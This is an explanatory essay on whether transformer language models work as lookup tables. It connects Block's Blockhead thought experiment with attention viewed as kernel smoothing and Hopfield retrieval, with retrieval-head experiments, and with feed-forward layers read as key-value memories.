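# Are transformers lookup tables? Attention and feed-forward layers as key-value memories

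## Block's table of conversations and the parts of a transformer

A lookup table pairs each input with a stored output, so its user finds the answer instead of working it out. The transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, which write text by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next. Engineers use lookup terms for several of the transformer's parts, and some critics describe the entire model as one huge table.

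Whether transformers are lookup tables is a question about how they work, and experiments can answer much of it. It also interests philosophers because of an imaginary machine in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The machine can carry on any conversation by finding each reply in a vast table, and most philosophers deny that it thinks. If a language model works the same way, they seem to have the same reason to deny that it thinks.

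### A machine that finds its replies

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is the computer. Block argued against reading the test as a definition, which would make intelligence a capacity for behaviour, so that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He set out to describe something that has this capacity but no intelligence. By intelligence he meant thought or reason, which nearly everybody has.

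Suppose the conversation lasts an hour. People type at a limited speed, and English has a limited number of words, so only finitely many strings of sentences fit into the hour. A very large team of programmers selects every one of these strings that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always says something sensible. To keep the replies in character, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The team stores all the selected strings on a tape. When the interrogator types a first sentence, A, the machine searches the tape for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C. The machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one, types its fourth sentence, and continues this way until the hour is over.

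The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives a small example in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). The judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine replies that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The machine searches its table for that whole exchange, which is the key. The value stored with it is a one-line reply, in which the machine supposes that it has passed the first part of the test. Block also describes a tree version, in which the programmers write exactly one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, and conversations with the same opening share a branch. The tree uses much less tape, but Block considers it no more intelligent.

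Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that psychologism is true, meaning that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. One system could therefore think and another not, even if they did, and would do, all the same things. Psychologism allows that a being could think without working as humans do. Block imagines Martians who talk and trade with us but whose psychology works quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism only denies that behaviour produced by certain kinds of processing is intelligent.

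Block's first objection to the machine's processing is that its replies echo the intelligence of other people. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other, and who plays brilliantly without knowing much about chess. But Block adds in a note that the real fault is that the machine's information processing is of the most elementary sort. A machine with the same tape, thrown together by a cosmic accident, would be just as unintelligent. Its processing would still lack what he calls "richness", a term he wishes he could explain better. By this reasoning, the fact that people wrote most of the text language models learn from does not settle whether the models are intelligent.

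Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published the idea before Block, in their preface to the 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. They pointed out that a machine could store an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input, including past history, and look up the right one in a "dictionary". They wrote that such a machine would satisfy Turing's test without matching the ordinary idea of thinking. Like Block, they wanted a definition of thinking to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses.

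Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus among philosophers that Blockhead is not intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* calls this verdict less than obvious, since the machine does process information, however inefficiently, and its behaviour might justify crediting it with some level of intelligence. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), accepts the verdict but disputes the reasoning. He argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Jack Copeland, who introduced a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, objects that Turing never offered a definition of intelligence. Turing needed his test to work only in the actual world, where nobody could build so large a table. That is a fair defence of Turing, but it doesn't refute psychologism,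 because Block was asking what intelligence is and needed the machine only to be logically possible.

### Computing a table's function and working as a table

Calling a language model a lookup table can mean either that it computes the same function as some table, pairing the same inputs with the same outputs, or that it produces its outputs as a table does, by retrieving them.

A language model computes the same function as some lookup table, but this tells us almost nothing about the model. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, whatever process originally computed it. A language model has a finite vocabulary and accepts texts up to some maximum length, so its possible inputs are finite in number. A table that listed every input alongside the model's probabilities for the next word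 would match the model exactly. A pocket calculator could be matched in the same way, and Block thinks a person could be too. He argues that the stimulation of our senses could be rounded off finely enough to make no difference to what we do. A person's possible histories over a given period would then be finite in number, and programmers could in principle catalogue them.

If sharing a function with a table were enough to rule out thought, it would rule out human thought too. Block's argument depends on distinguishing the claim that a system shares a function with a table from the claim that it works as one. Aunt Bertha and the machine give the same replies, but only she thinks, because they arrive at those replies differently. So only the claim that a language model works as a table bears on his conclusion.

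McDermott disputes this step. He imagines a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately and has to run for only an hour. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it. They replace one repeated block of instructions with several copies, which makes the code longer but saves some tests. Enough changes of this kind would turn the model of Aunt Bertha into a gigantic cascade of if-statements, equivalent to Block's table. The program's abilities stay the same throughout, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

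This is a problem for anyone who wants a sharp boundary, but it is a weaker objection to the view that the two ends of the series differ, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Along the series, work that the original program did during the conversation moves into preparing the table, until at the end the program only has to find the entry.

### Four marks of a table

Whether a transformer works as a lookup table can be judged by four features, which a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 illustrates. First, the table has one entry per input, with 144 cells for 144 pairs of numbers and no answer for 13 × 12. Second, its outputs are stored in advance, so the 56 under 7 × 8 is there before anyone looks it up. Third, its entries are independent, so if 7 × 8 is misprinted as 54, every other cell is still right, even the one for 8 × 7. Fourth, the reader gets from input to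 output in a single step, with no intermediate result.

A procedure can be made of lookups and still lack the marks of a lookup table when taken as a whole. A pupil who multiplies 347 by 28 on paper looks up the products of single digits in the multiplication table, but has no entry for 347 × 28 and must work it out, using the results of earlier steps in later ones. A pupil who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get this answer wrong, along with many others.

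Blockhead has all four marks, at least in its tree version. It stores one reply for each conversation so far, a programmer wrote each reply in advance, changing one reply leaves the others unchanged, and each turn takes one retrieval. The tape version differs slightly because several strings may begin the same way. The machine then picks one of them at random, which is no reason to think more highly of it.

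Philosophers dispute whether any such list is principled. McDermott, for example, denies that trivial and nontrivial mechanisms are easy to tell apart. Block himself doubted that unintelligent machines that could pass the Turing test would share any interesting type of processing.

Block's doubt came from a different imaginary machine, a robot whose computer holds a description of one person's psychological mechanisms. When someone asks the robot a question, the computer deduces from the description what that person would answer, and the robot gives that answer. It retrieves no replies and has none of the four marks. Block still thought it arguably unintelligent, though he admitted he had sketched only part of an argument. So the marks can help settle whether a transformer works as a table, but a transformer that lacked them might fail to think for some other reason.

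### One sentence through a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (2025), a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin, gives the example "Thanks for all the". Readers of Douglas Adams will expect the next word to be "fish". If a transformer predicts "fish", it does so in the following way.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens. Rarer words are split into fragments that may not make linguistic sense. For example, Millière and Buckner note that GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. In the textbook's illustration, our four words have the numbers 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224.

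The model then turns each number into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It has an embedding table with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and it copies out rows 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. In the original transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, each row had 512 numbers. This step is a lookup in the strictest sense because each token has its own row, training fixed the row's contents beforehand, changing one row doesn't affect the others, and the model fetches a row in one step. The token "bank" gets the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, so later steps have to account for context.

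The vectors must also encode word order. In the simplest design, the model has another table with a row for each position in the text, and it adds the row for position 1 to the vector for "Thanks", the row for position 2 to the vector for "for", and so on.

There are now four vectors, one for each token, and the rest of the computation changes them. Researchers call the vector at each position its residual stream because each layer computes something from the vector accumulated so far and adds the result to it. Layers don't have to overwrite what was there before, so the stream can carry information about the original token along with what later layers have added.

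The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer lets one position collect information from others, and it is the only part of the transformer that does so. In a sentence that starts "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the position of "it" can draw on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", the two things the pronoun might refer to. In models that write text from left to right, a position can collect only from itself and earlier positions. In our example, the position of "the" can therefore collect from "Thanks", "for" and "all". An attention layer usually contains several heads that work in parallel. Each has its own parameters (the numbers that training fixes), so different heads can pick up different relations between words.

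A feed-forward layer processes the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. In the original transformer, the first matrix expanded the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second brought it back to 512. Each feed-forward layer has its own two matrices, which it uses at every position.

An attention layer and a feed-forward layer together make up a block. The model stacks many blocks, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin, and each block takes the output of the one below as its input. Low in the stack, the vector at the position of "the" still mainly represents the word "the", but near the top it usually represents the word that should come next.

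After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, often by using the embedding table in reverse. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked well, "fish" has a high probability. This completes one forward pass, a single run of the input through all the layers. The software chooses either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and appends it to the text. It then computes the next token from the lengthened text, so each continuation depends on the whole conversation so far, as with Blockhead.

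The one undoubted table in this outline is the embedding table (or two, counting the one for positions). Its entries are vectors for fragments of text, whereas Blockhead's are finished sentences. No component is designed to store replies, but the model may still store some, because training could in principle spread memorised passages over the matrices of the other layers. Language models certainly memorise some text. Millière and Buckner mention lawsuits, including one by the *New York Times*, that document long stretches of copyrighted text that the models reproduced word for word.

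### Who has called language models tables

Yetman has collected the main statements of the view that language models, or neural networks in general, work like tables. The broadest comes from the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King (2009), who wrote well before the transformer existed. On their account, experience changes how neural networks respond because it "rewires them to implement a new look-up table". They add that systems based on tables "only give back what has been already put in". Their claim is about mechanism, and it places the table in the connections that learning has altered.

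The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) wrote that to respond coherently as a conversation moves into unfamiliar territory, a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". Yetman reads this as the demand for an infinitely long lookup table. But the claim is about what a system would need to converse coherently if it had only memorised pairs. Since no system can store infinitely many pairs, the claim implies that such a system must eventually break down. It would be odd to use it as a description of a model that kept up the conversation.

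Bender and colleagues (2021) famously described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training, guided by probabilistic information about how they combine. Yetman distinguishes two readings of this phrase. On the first, models combine words according to statistics of their use, which describes the task but not how a model carries it out. On the second, models draw at random from a table of observed combinations, which is a claim about the algorithm. Even on this stronger reading, a model only partly resembles Blockhead. Blockhead doesn't stitch anything together, because its programmers have already written each reply in full, whereas a machine that assembles new sequences from stored pieces needs some way of deciding which pieces fit.

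In the most recent and bluntest of these statements, Dentella and colleagues (2024) contend that language models predict "fossilized patterns" from their training texts and "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns". If a "pattern" is a particular string of words, the claim puts language models close to Block's machine. But if the word also covers something as abstract as the agreement of a verb with its subject, a model could reproduce a pattern in a sentence that nobody has ever written, and no table of stored sentences would contain that sentence.

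Millière and Buckner suggest treating the idea that language models are "Blockheads come to life" as a null hypothesis and seeing whether the evidence forces us to reject it. They do not think it survives, and neither does Yetman, who points to correct answers on inputs that were missing from the training data. But they take it seriously, citing experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2021) in which neural networks learned the labels of huge sets of examples that had been labelled at random. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could succeed only by memorising them. Networks of this general kind can therefore do what a table does. How much a transformer ordinarily works this way depends on what happens inside its layers.

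## Attention: blending stored values by similarity

Attention lets one position in a text collect information from others using queries, keys and values, terms that programmers also use for lookup tables. When a program supplies a query to a table, it gets back the value stored under the matching key, or nothing if no key matches. In attention, the query rarely equals a key and doesn't need to. The model compares the query with every key and returns a mixture of all the values, usually giving the most weight to those whose keys are most similar to the query.

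### From scores to a weighted average

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, put the operation into one formula:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position in the text. In a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", an attention head working at the position of "it" multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at this and every earlier position by a second learned matrix to get keys, and by a third to get values. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the three learned matrices let the same vector serve as the item the head is working on, an item to compare with it, and an item that contributes to the output. In the original transformer, each attention layer had eight heads, and each query, key and value had 64 numbers.

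The head scores each key by taking its dot product with the query, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The score is high if both vectors are long and point in similar directions. The matrix QKᵀ contains all these scores.

The head then divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the queries and keys, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the numbers in the vectors are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of d. With 64 numbers, scores of 8 or −8 would be typical, and dividing by 8 brings them to about 1 or −1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that, without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are almost too small to learn from.

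The softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products.

Suppose that three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. To keep things simple, let their values be the single numbers 10, 20 and 60 instead of lists of 64. The powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is about 16.95. None of the three positions stores that number. Other scores produce quite different outputs from the same values:

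| Scores | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 16.95 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | 10.0005 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, almost 0 | 15.00 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 30.00 |

Multiplying the original scores by ten makes the output almost exactly 10, the value an ordinary table would return for the best match. When all the scores are equal, the output is the plain average of the values. The same formula can therefore act as a table lookup or an average, and training can move a head towards either by changing the matrices that produce its queries and keys.

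### Attention as kernel smoothing

Statisticians were using averages of this kind long before the transformer. An estate agent could price a house by looking up the most similar house sold recently and copying its price. Averaging the prices of the five most similar houses would give less erratic estimates. The agent could also average all recent sales, giving more weight to houses more similar to the one being priced. E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed this kind of weighted average in 1964. It is called kernel smoothing, after the kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are.

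*Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) showed that attention is also kernel smoothing. The query corresponds to the new house, the keys to the houses already sold and the values to their prices. The kernel is e raised to the power of the scaled dot product of the query and key. Strictly speaking, a kernel has to be symmetric, and this one isn't. Queries and keys are computed with different matrices, so one word can match another strongly without the reverse being true. Tsai and colleagues used a looser definition and found that symmetric kernels performed about as well on translation and text prediction.

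In a common version of kernel smoothing, each case's weight in the average falls off with its distance from the new case along a bell curve. *DiScoFormer* (2025) proves that attention computes this average, except that it multiplies each key's weight by a factor that grows with the key's length. The factor cancels out if all the keys are equally long. Otherwise, a long key can outweigh one that is closer to the query, so "similarity" is a slightly loose word for what attention measures.

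Because the softmax divides by the total, the output is always a convex combination of the values, meaning an average whose weights are never negative and add up to 1, as *A Coulomb Particle Model for Learning Kernel Attention in Transformers* (2026) notes. If the values are 10, 20 and 60, the output can't be below 10 or above 60, whatever the scores are.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out the connection independently before finding that Tsai and colleagues had published it. In his online notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), he complains that "attention" is a misleading name, since human attention is selective and this operation gives some weight to every available vector. But he doesn't think that calling a key step in language models kernel smoothing belittles them, and he points out that able people worked on kernel methods for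 years without achieving anything like what these models do.

The estate agent's records exist before the new house comes onto the market, whereas a head's known cases are the positions in the text that the model is processing. The model doesn't keep its training texts for comparison, so it has to apply what it learned from them through its parameters.

### Hopfield networks, old and modern

Attention also has an exact counterpart in a model of memory. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recalls a whole item from part of it. In his example, a content-addressable memory stores a reference to a 1941 physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. It should be able to retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal memory would retrieve it even from the misspelling "Vannier".

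Hopfield's network consists of units that are either on or off, and a memory is a pattern of their states. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two units that are in the same state and weakens it between any two that differ. To recall the pattern, the network starts from a state that resembles it. The units then update at random times. Each adds up the signals from the others, weighted by the connections, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold and off if it falls short. Hopfield defined an energy that these changes can only lower, so the network eventually comes to rest, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. If the network doesn't hold too many patterns, each has its own valley.

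The network can store up to about 0.15 patterns per unit. In simulations with 100 units, it recalled five stored patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen stored, it recalled about half with fewer than five errors, and the rest changed into quite different patterns. Adding patterns beyond the limit eventually makes all of them irretrievable. The patterns all share the same connections, so they aren't independent of each other like the entries in a table.

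Hopfield regarded blending as a defect of earlier memory models, which were linear. Given a 60:40 mixture of two learned stimuli, such a model would produce a 60:40 mixture of their responses, which he considered generally meaningless. His own network would very probably settle on the response to the stronger stimulus.

Later researchers changed the energy function to make room for many more patterns. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, then extended the network from on-off units to continuous numbers. If ξ is the network's current state and the columns of X are the stored patterns, one update is:

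new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The network compares its state with each pattern, turns the similarities into weights and moves to the weighted average of the patterns. The number β sets how much of the weight goes to the best match. With the state as the query, the patterns as the keys and β set to 1/√d, this update is the same as attention, except that attention has a final multiplication that turns keys into values. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that such a network can store a number of patterns that grows exponentially with their length. They also proved that one update usually lands very close to the right pattern if that pattern is clearly different from the others.

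If the network keeps updating, it can settle in three kinds of state. It reaches a single pattern if that pattern stands well apart from the rest, an average of a few patterns if they resemble one another, and an average of all the patterns if none stands out. The outputs of about 10, 15 and 30 in the table of scores illustrate these cases after a single update.

To find out which case is typical, Ramsauer and colleagues examined BERT, a transformer from 2018 that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted the fewest positions that together held 90% of the weight. (With scores of 2, 1 and 0, two of the three positions are enough.) Many heads in the lower layers needed more than half of all the positions. The middle layers contained both broad and narrow heads. In the last layers, most heads needed between a thirty-second and an eighth of the positions, which is 10 to 40 in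 a text of 320 tokens. So most of BERT's heads averaged values from many positions, and few retrieved a single value.

The equivalence holds only under certain conditions. Ramsauer and colleagues derived the values from the keys, whereas a transformer computes them with a separate matrix. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states the equivalence only for a single head whose matrices leave the vectors unchanged. According to *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025), attention is a limiting case of a wider family of Hopfield networks. Each attention layer in a transformer also performs just one update and passes the result on, rather than repeating the update until the state settles.

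One update can still retrieve a value cleanly because the softmax uses an exponential. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an informal paper, compares attention with a linear memory that weights each value by the raw dot product. It estimates the ratio of noise from the wrong values to signal from the right one. For N stored pairs with random keys of length d, the ratio is about N/d in the linear memory and, with attention's exponential and scaling, about N/e^(2(√d − 1)). With 1,000 pairs and keys of 64 numbers, the noise is about 16 times the signal in the linear memory and less than a thousandth of the signal in attention. The estimate assumes that keys are random and that the query matches a stored key exactly. In real text, keys aren't random and exact matches are rare. But the calculation explains how attention can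 come so close to reading a table even though it gives every value some weight.

### Heads that copy from long texts

Some attention heads in trained language models come close to acting as lookup tables. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. One needle was a tip to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park on a sunny day. They counted a head as copying a token if, when the model wrote that token, the head gave its largest weight to the same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

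Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests on each of a range of models. Only 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. When they masked, or switched off, about 50 of the top retrieval heads, roughly 5% of all heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. With some of the retrieval heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them masked, it still wrote fluently but made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking hardly affected answers that a model could give directly from its training, so these heads seem to retrieve information from the prompt.

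In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) repeated the test with secret passphrases of five random letters and digits, which no model could have memorised in training. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, between 4% and 9% of the heads qualified as retrieval heads. When Bayram masked the 87 retrieval heads in one model, that model's accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Masking 87 random heads had no effect.

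It is less clear which heads do the retrieving. Bayram detected them in two ways, and in one model the two sets shared only 22% of their heads. The copying criterion may also be too narrow, because verbatim copying seems to be only part of how models retrieve. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) selected heads by how much weight they gave to relevant passages when the model read a question, whether or not they copied any words. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 copying heads. Masking the 32 heads selected this way made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm.

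Retrieval depends on finding the right position as well as having room for its contents. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) separates these two requirements in theory. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) present evidence that finding the position is the tighter constraint. They trained models that differed only in how attention's parameters were divided among heads. At 3 billion parameters, a model with 32 narrow heads averaged 36 out of 100 on a set of long-text tasks, most of them needle tests, and one with 8 wide heads averaged 51. Among smaller models with equal numbers of heads, those with wide queries and keys and narrow values averaged 38, against 31 for the reverse design. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so the size of this smaller gap is uncertain.

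Even so, ordinary attention copies unreliably. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added a head built for copying to models and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number hidden in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, 16 times the length used in training. Models with ordinary attention found it 50% of the time without the extra head and 55% with it. Models whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens at a time improved from 14% to 99%.

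### Is a blend retrieved or computed?

One reason to call attention retrieval is that a head can only average the values it has, and when one score is far above the rest, it returns practically that value alone. *DySCO* (2026), which presents a method for improving models on long texts, describes retrieval heads as doing "explicit token lookup and copy-paste". Zhang and colleagues used heads to search text. They ranked passages by the weight that their selected heads gave them, then had the model answer from the top passages alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, this improved performance by more than 10% over giving the model the whole text.

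The limit applies to each head separately. An attention layer joins the outputs of its heads and multiplies them by another matrix, so the vector it adds to the residual stream need not be an average of any stored values. But Shalizi observes that this step can produce only linear combinations of the heads' averages.

One argument on the other side is that a blend can be new, as 16.95 was. Vaswani and colleagues saw averaging as a drawback because it blurs positions together, and they used several heads partly to counteract it. But a blend can also be useful. When a model reaches "it" in the sentence about the chicken, the pronoun could still refer to either the chicken or the road. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that a representation of "it" at this point might have aspects of both. Hopfield would have considered such a mixture a failed recall, but here it fits what a reader knows so far. Still,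 novelty alone doesn't prove much. Any calculator can produce an average that nobody stored, and Block would probably not have credited his machine with thought just because it averaged its replies.

A better argument for computation is that the entries are computed. Blockhead's programmers finished its tape before any conversation began, whereas an attention head has no keys or values until there is a text. Above the first layer, the head computes them from vectors that contain the results of earlier layers. Tokui and colleagues found that retrieval depends heavily on parts of the model outside attention's own matrices. They kept those matrices frozen while training their smaller models further on long texts. The models with the widest heads still gained about 7 points at retrieval, though those with the narrowest gained nothing. Training the attention matrices as well added only about 2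 points in each case.

Training also determines what counts as a match. Blockhead compares strings of letters by a rule its programmers fixed in advance, whereas a transformer learns the matrices that determine which queries match which keys. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) describes attention as retrieval by content. It notes that earlier statistical work usually assumed a fixed measure of similarity, which left unclear how retrieval works when attention is learned.

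A defender of the retrieval view can reply that the learned match is itself a kind of memory. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) analyses a small transformer whose attention matrices store associations between pairs of vectors, and these associations determine which positions match. (Induction heads are circuits that continue repeated sequences.) On this account, one retrieval determines what else the model retrieves. This describes the mechanism fairly, but it makes attention less like a single lookup in a list of finished answers.

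Bayram's passphrases show how much this matters. Even ignoring case, there are more than 60 million possible five-character codes of letters and digits. Blockhead could repeat whichever code it was given only if its programmers had written a separate conversation branch for each one. A transformer needs no entry for any particular code, because a few dozen heads can copy whichever one appears in the text by looking it up in a table that the model builds as it processes that text.

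## Feed-forward layers as memories of patterns and outputs

An attention head computes its keys and values from the text it is reading. A feed-forward layer also compares its input with keys and adds up the matching values, but its keys and values are parameters fixed during training. In this respect, the layer is closer to Blockhead's tape. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that these layers also hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. They are therefore the obvious place to look for a table of what a model has learned.

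### Fixed keys and fixed values

Geva and colleagues write the layer as:

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one position in the text, and K and V are the layer's two matrices. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer takes the dot product of x with every key, and the function f turns these scores into coefficients. In the simplest version, f sets negative scores to zero. The layer then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. The formula leaves out some constants that layers usually add. Geva and colleagues call a key together with its value a memory, while others call it a neuron. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the second term and applies the same formula to neurons that take part in arithmetic.

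If f were a softmax, the formula would describe attention over a fixed set of keys and values. Without the softmax, the coefficients need not add up to 1. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the values of 10, 20 and 60 that gave an attention head an output of 16.95, a feed-forward layer would return 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 0 × 60 = 40. Doubling the scores would raise the output to 80, which is more than any of the stored values. The layer can also return zero when no key has a positive score, whereas an attention head always has to distribute a total weight of 1 among its values.

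Many newer models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which each memory has two keys and its coefficient is the product of two matches. The coefficient can then be negative, so the layer can subtract a value as well as add it.

A feed-forward layer compares its fixed keys with a vector that depends on context. By the time the vector for "bank" reaches the layer, attention has usually mixed in information from the words before it, so the same word can activate different memories in different sentences. *MemoryLLM* (2026) presents a design whose feed-forward layers instead receive plain token embeddings, with no context.

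### Patterns in the keys, words in the values

To find out what the memories contain, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with 4,096 memories in each layer and 65,536 in all. They picked ten keys at random from each layer. For each key, they went through every sentence in the training text, cutting it off after each word in turn, and recorded which of these fragments produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students then read the top 25 fragments for each key and noted any pattern that appeared in at least three fragments.

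The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments matched a pattern. In the lower layers, most patterns were about wording. One key in the first layer responded to fragments that ended in "substitutes", and one in the fifth responded to fragments that ended in "press", whether they were about a video game button or a press conference. From the tenth layer up, most patterns were about meaning. A key in the last layer responded to fragments about television shows that had no wording in common.

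To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues assumed that each one could be treated as the model's final output, and converted it into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If a memory works like an entry in a table, its value should favour the word that tends to follow its key's pattern. They therefore checked whether the value's most probable word matched the word that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, and in higher layers the rate rose to 3.5%. Random guessing would succeed about 0.0004% of the time, so chance doesn't explain the matches, but the great majority of memories still failed the test. The lower layers may represent words differently from the output, in which case this method can't interpret their values.

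Some individual memories look like table entries. The top word of one value in the fifteenth layer was "part", and "part" was also the next word in 92% of the 50 fragments that activated its key most, including one that broke off after "owing in large". Such cases are a minority even among the 100 values that favoured one word most strongly. For 46 of those, the top word matched the next word in at least one of their key's top 50 fragments.

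### Predictions that no single memory makes

Geva and colleagues then ran 4,000 text fragments from outside the training set through the model. A typical fragment activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, or roughly 400 to 2,000. The researchers compared the top word of the layer's combined output with the top word of each memory. In every layer, the output's top word didn't match that of any memory at least 68% of the time.

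The layer's top word can differ from the top word of every memory in it, because the layer adds up the memories' scores for all words. Suppose two memories are equally active. One gives "cat" 5 points, "dog" 4 and "fish" none, and the other gives "fish" 5, "dog" 4 and "cat" none. The layer's top word is "dog", with 8 points, although neither memory scores it highest.

A table with one entry per input can only return what is already written in one of its cells, so someone who read every cell would see every answer it could give. A feed-forward layer's values are also stored in advance, but its output usually isn't, so someone who read the top word of every memory in the layer would miss most of its predictions.

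When at least one memory did agree with the layer, 60% of the predictions were very common words such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the fragments were shorter than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model may have "cached" very common patterns in single memories.

The model then adds the layer's output to the residual stream, which usually favours a word already. In most cases, that word remained the top prediction. When the top prediction changed, the new word was rarely the one the feed-forward layer ranked first. More often, it was a word that neither the layer nor the residual stream had ranked first.

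### Are single memories the right units?

A defender of the table view could reply that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the real entries might be combinations of neurons rather than the single neurons Geva and colleagues examined. Many researchers now look for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few items, called features, from a large set. They hope that each feature has a single meaning.

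In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are easier to understand than the layer's own memories. In one test, a language model was given texts that activated a feature, described the feature in words, and then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, the memories scored 0.71 and the autoencoder's features 0.78. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest coefficients for each input, the memories scored 0.77. However, a transformer with random weights scored 0.68, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature means anything.

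One of the researchers also judged 50 memories and 50 autoencoder features by eye, without knowing where they came from. He or she found no clear pattern in 36 of the memories and 35 of the features. In the earlier result every key had a pattern, but the standard was more lenient, since a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 fragments.

The ten largest of the Gemma layer's 9,216 coefficients accounted for only 16% of the variation in its output, and the figure was 24% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. So these newer models also combine many memories at once. Ye and colleagues compared the memories in the Gemma layer with the features of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer while using few features at a time. Only 5.7% of the memories had a close counterpart among these features, and 41% had no similar feature. If the layer had a definite list of entries, as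 a table does, the two methods of reading it should agree more closely.

### Finding and changing a fact

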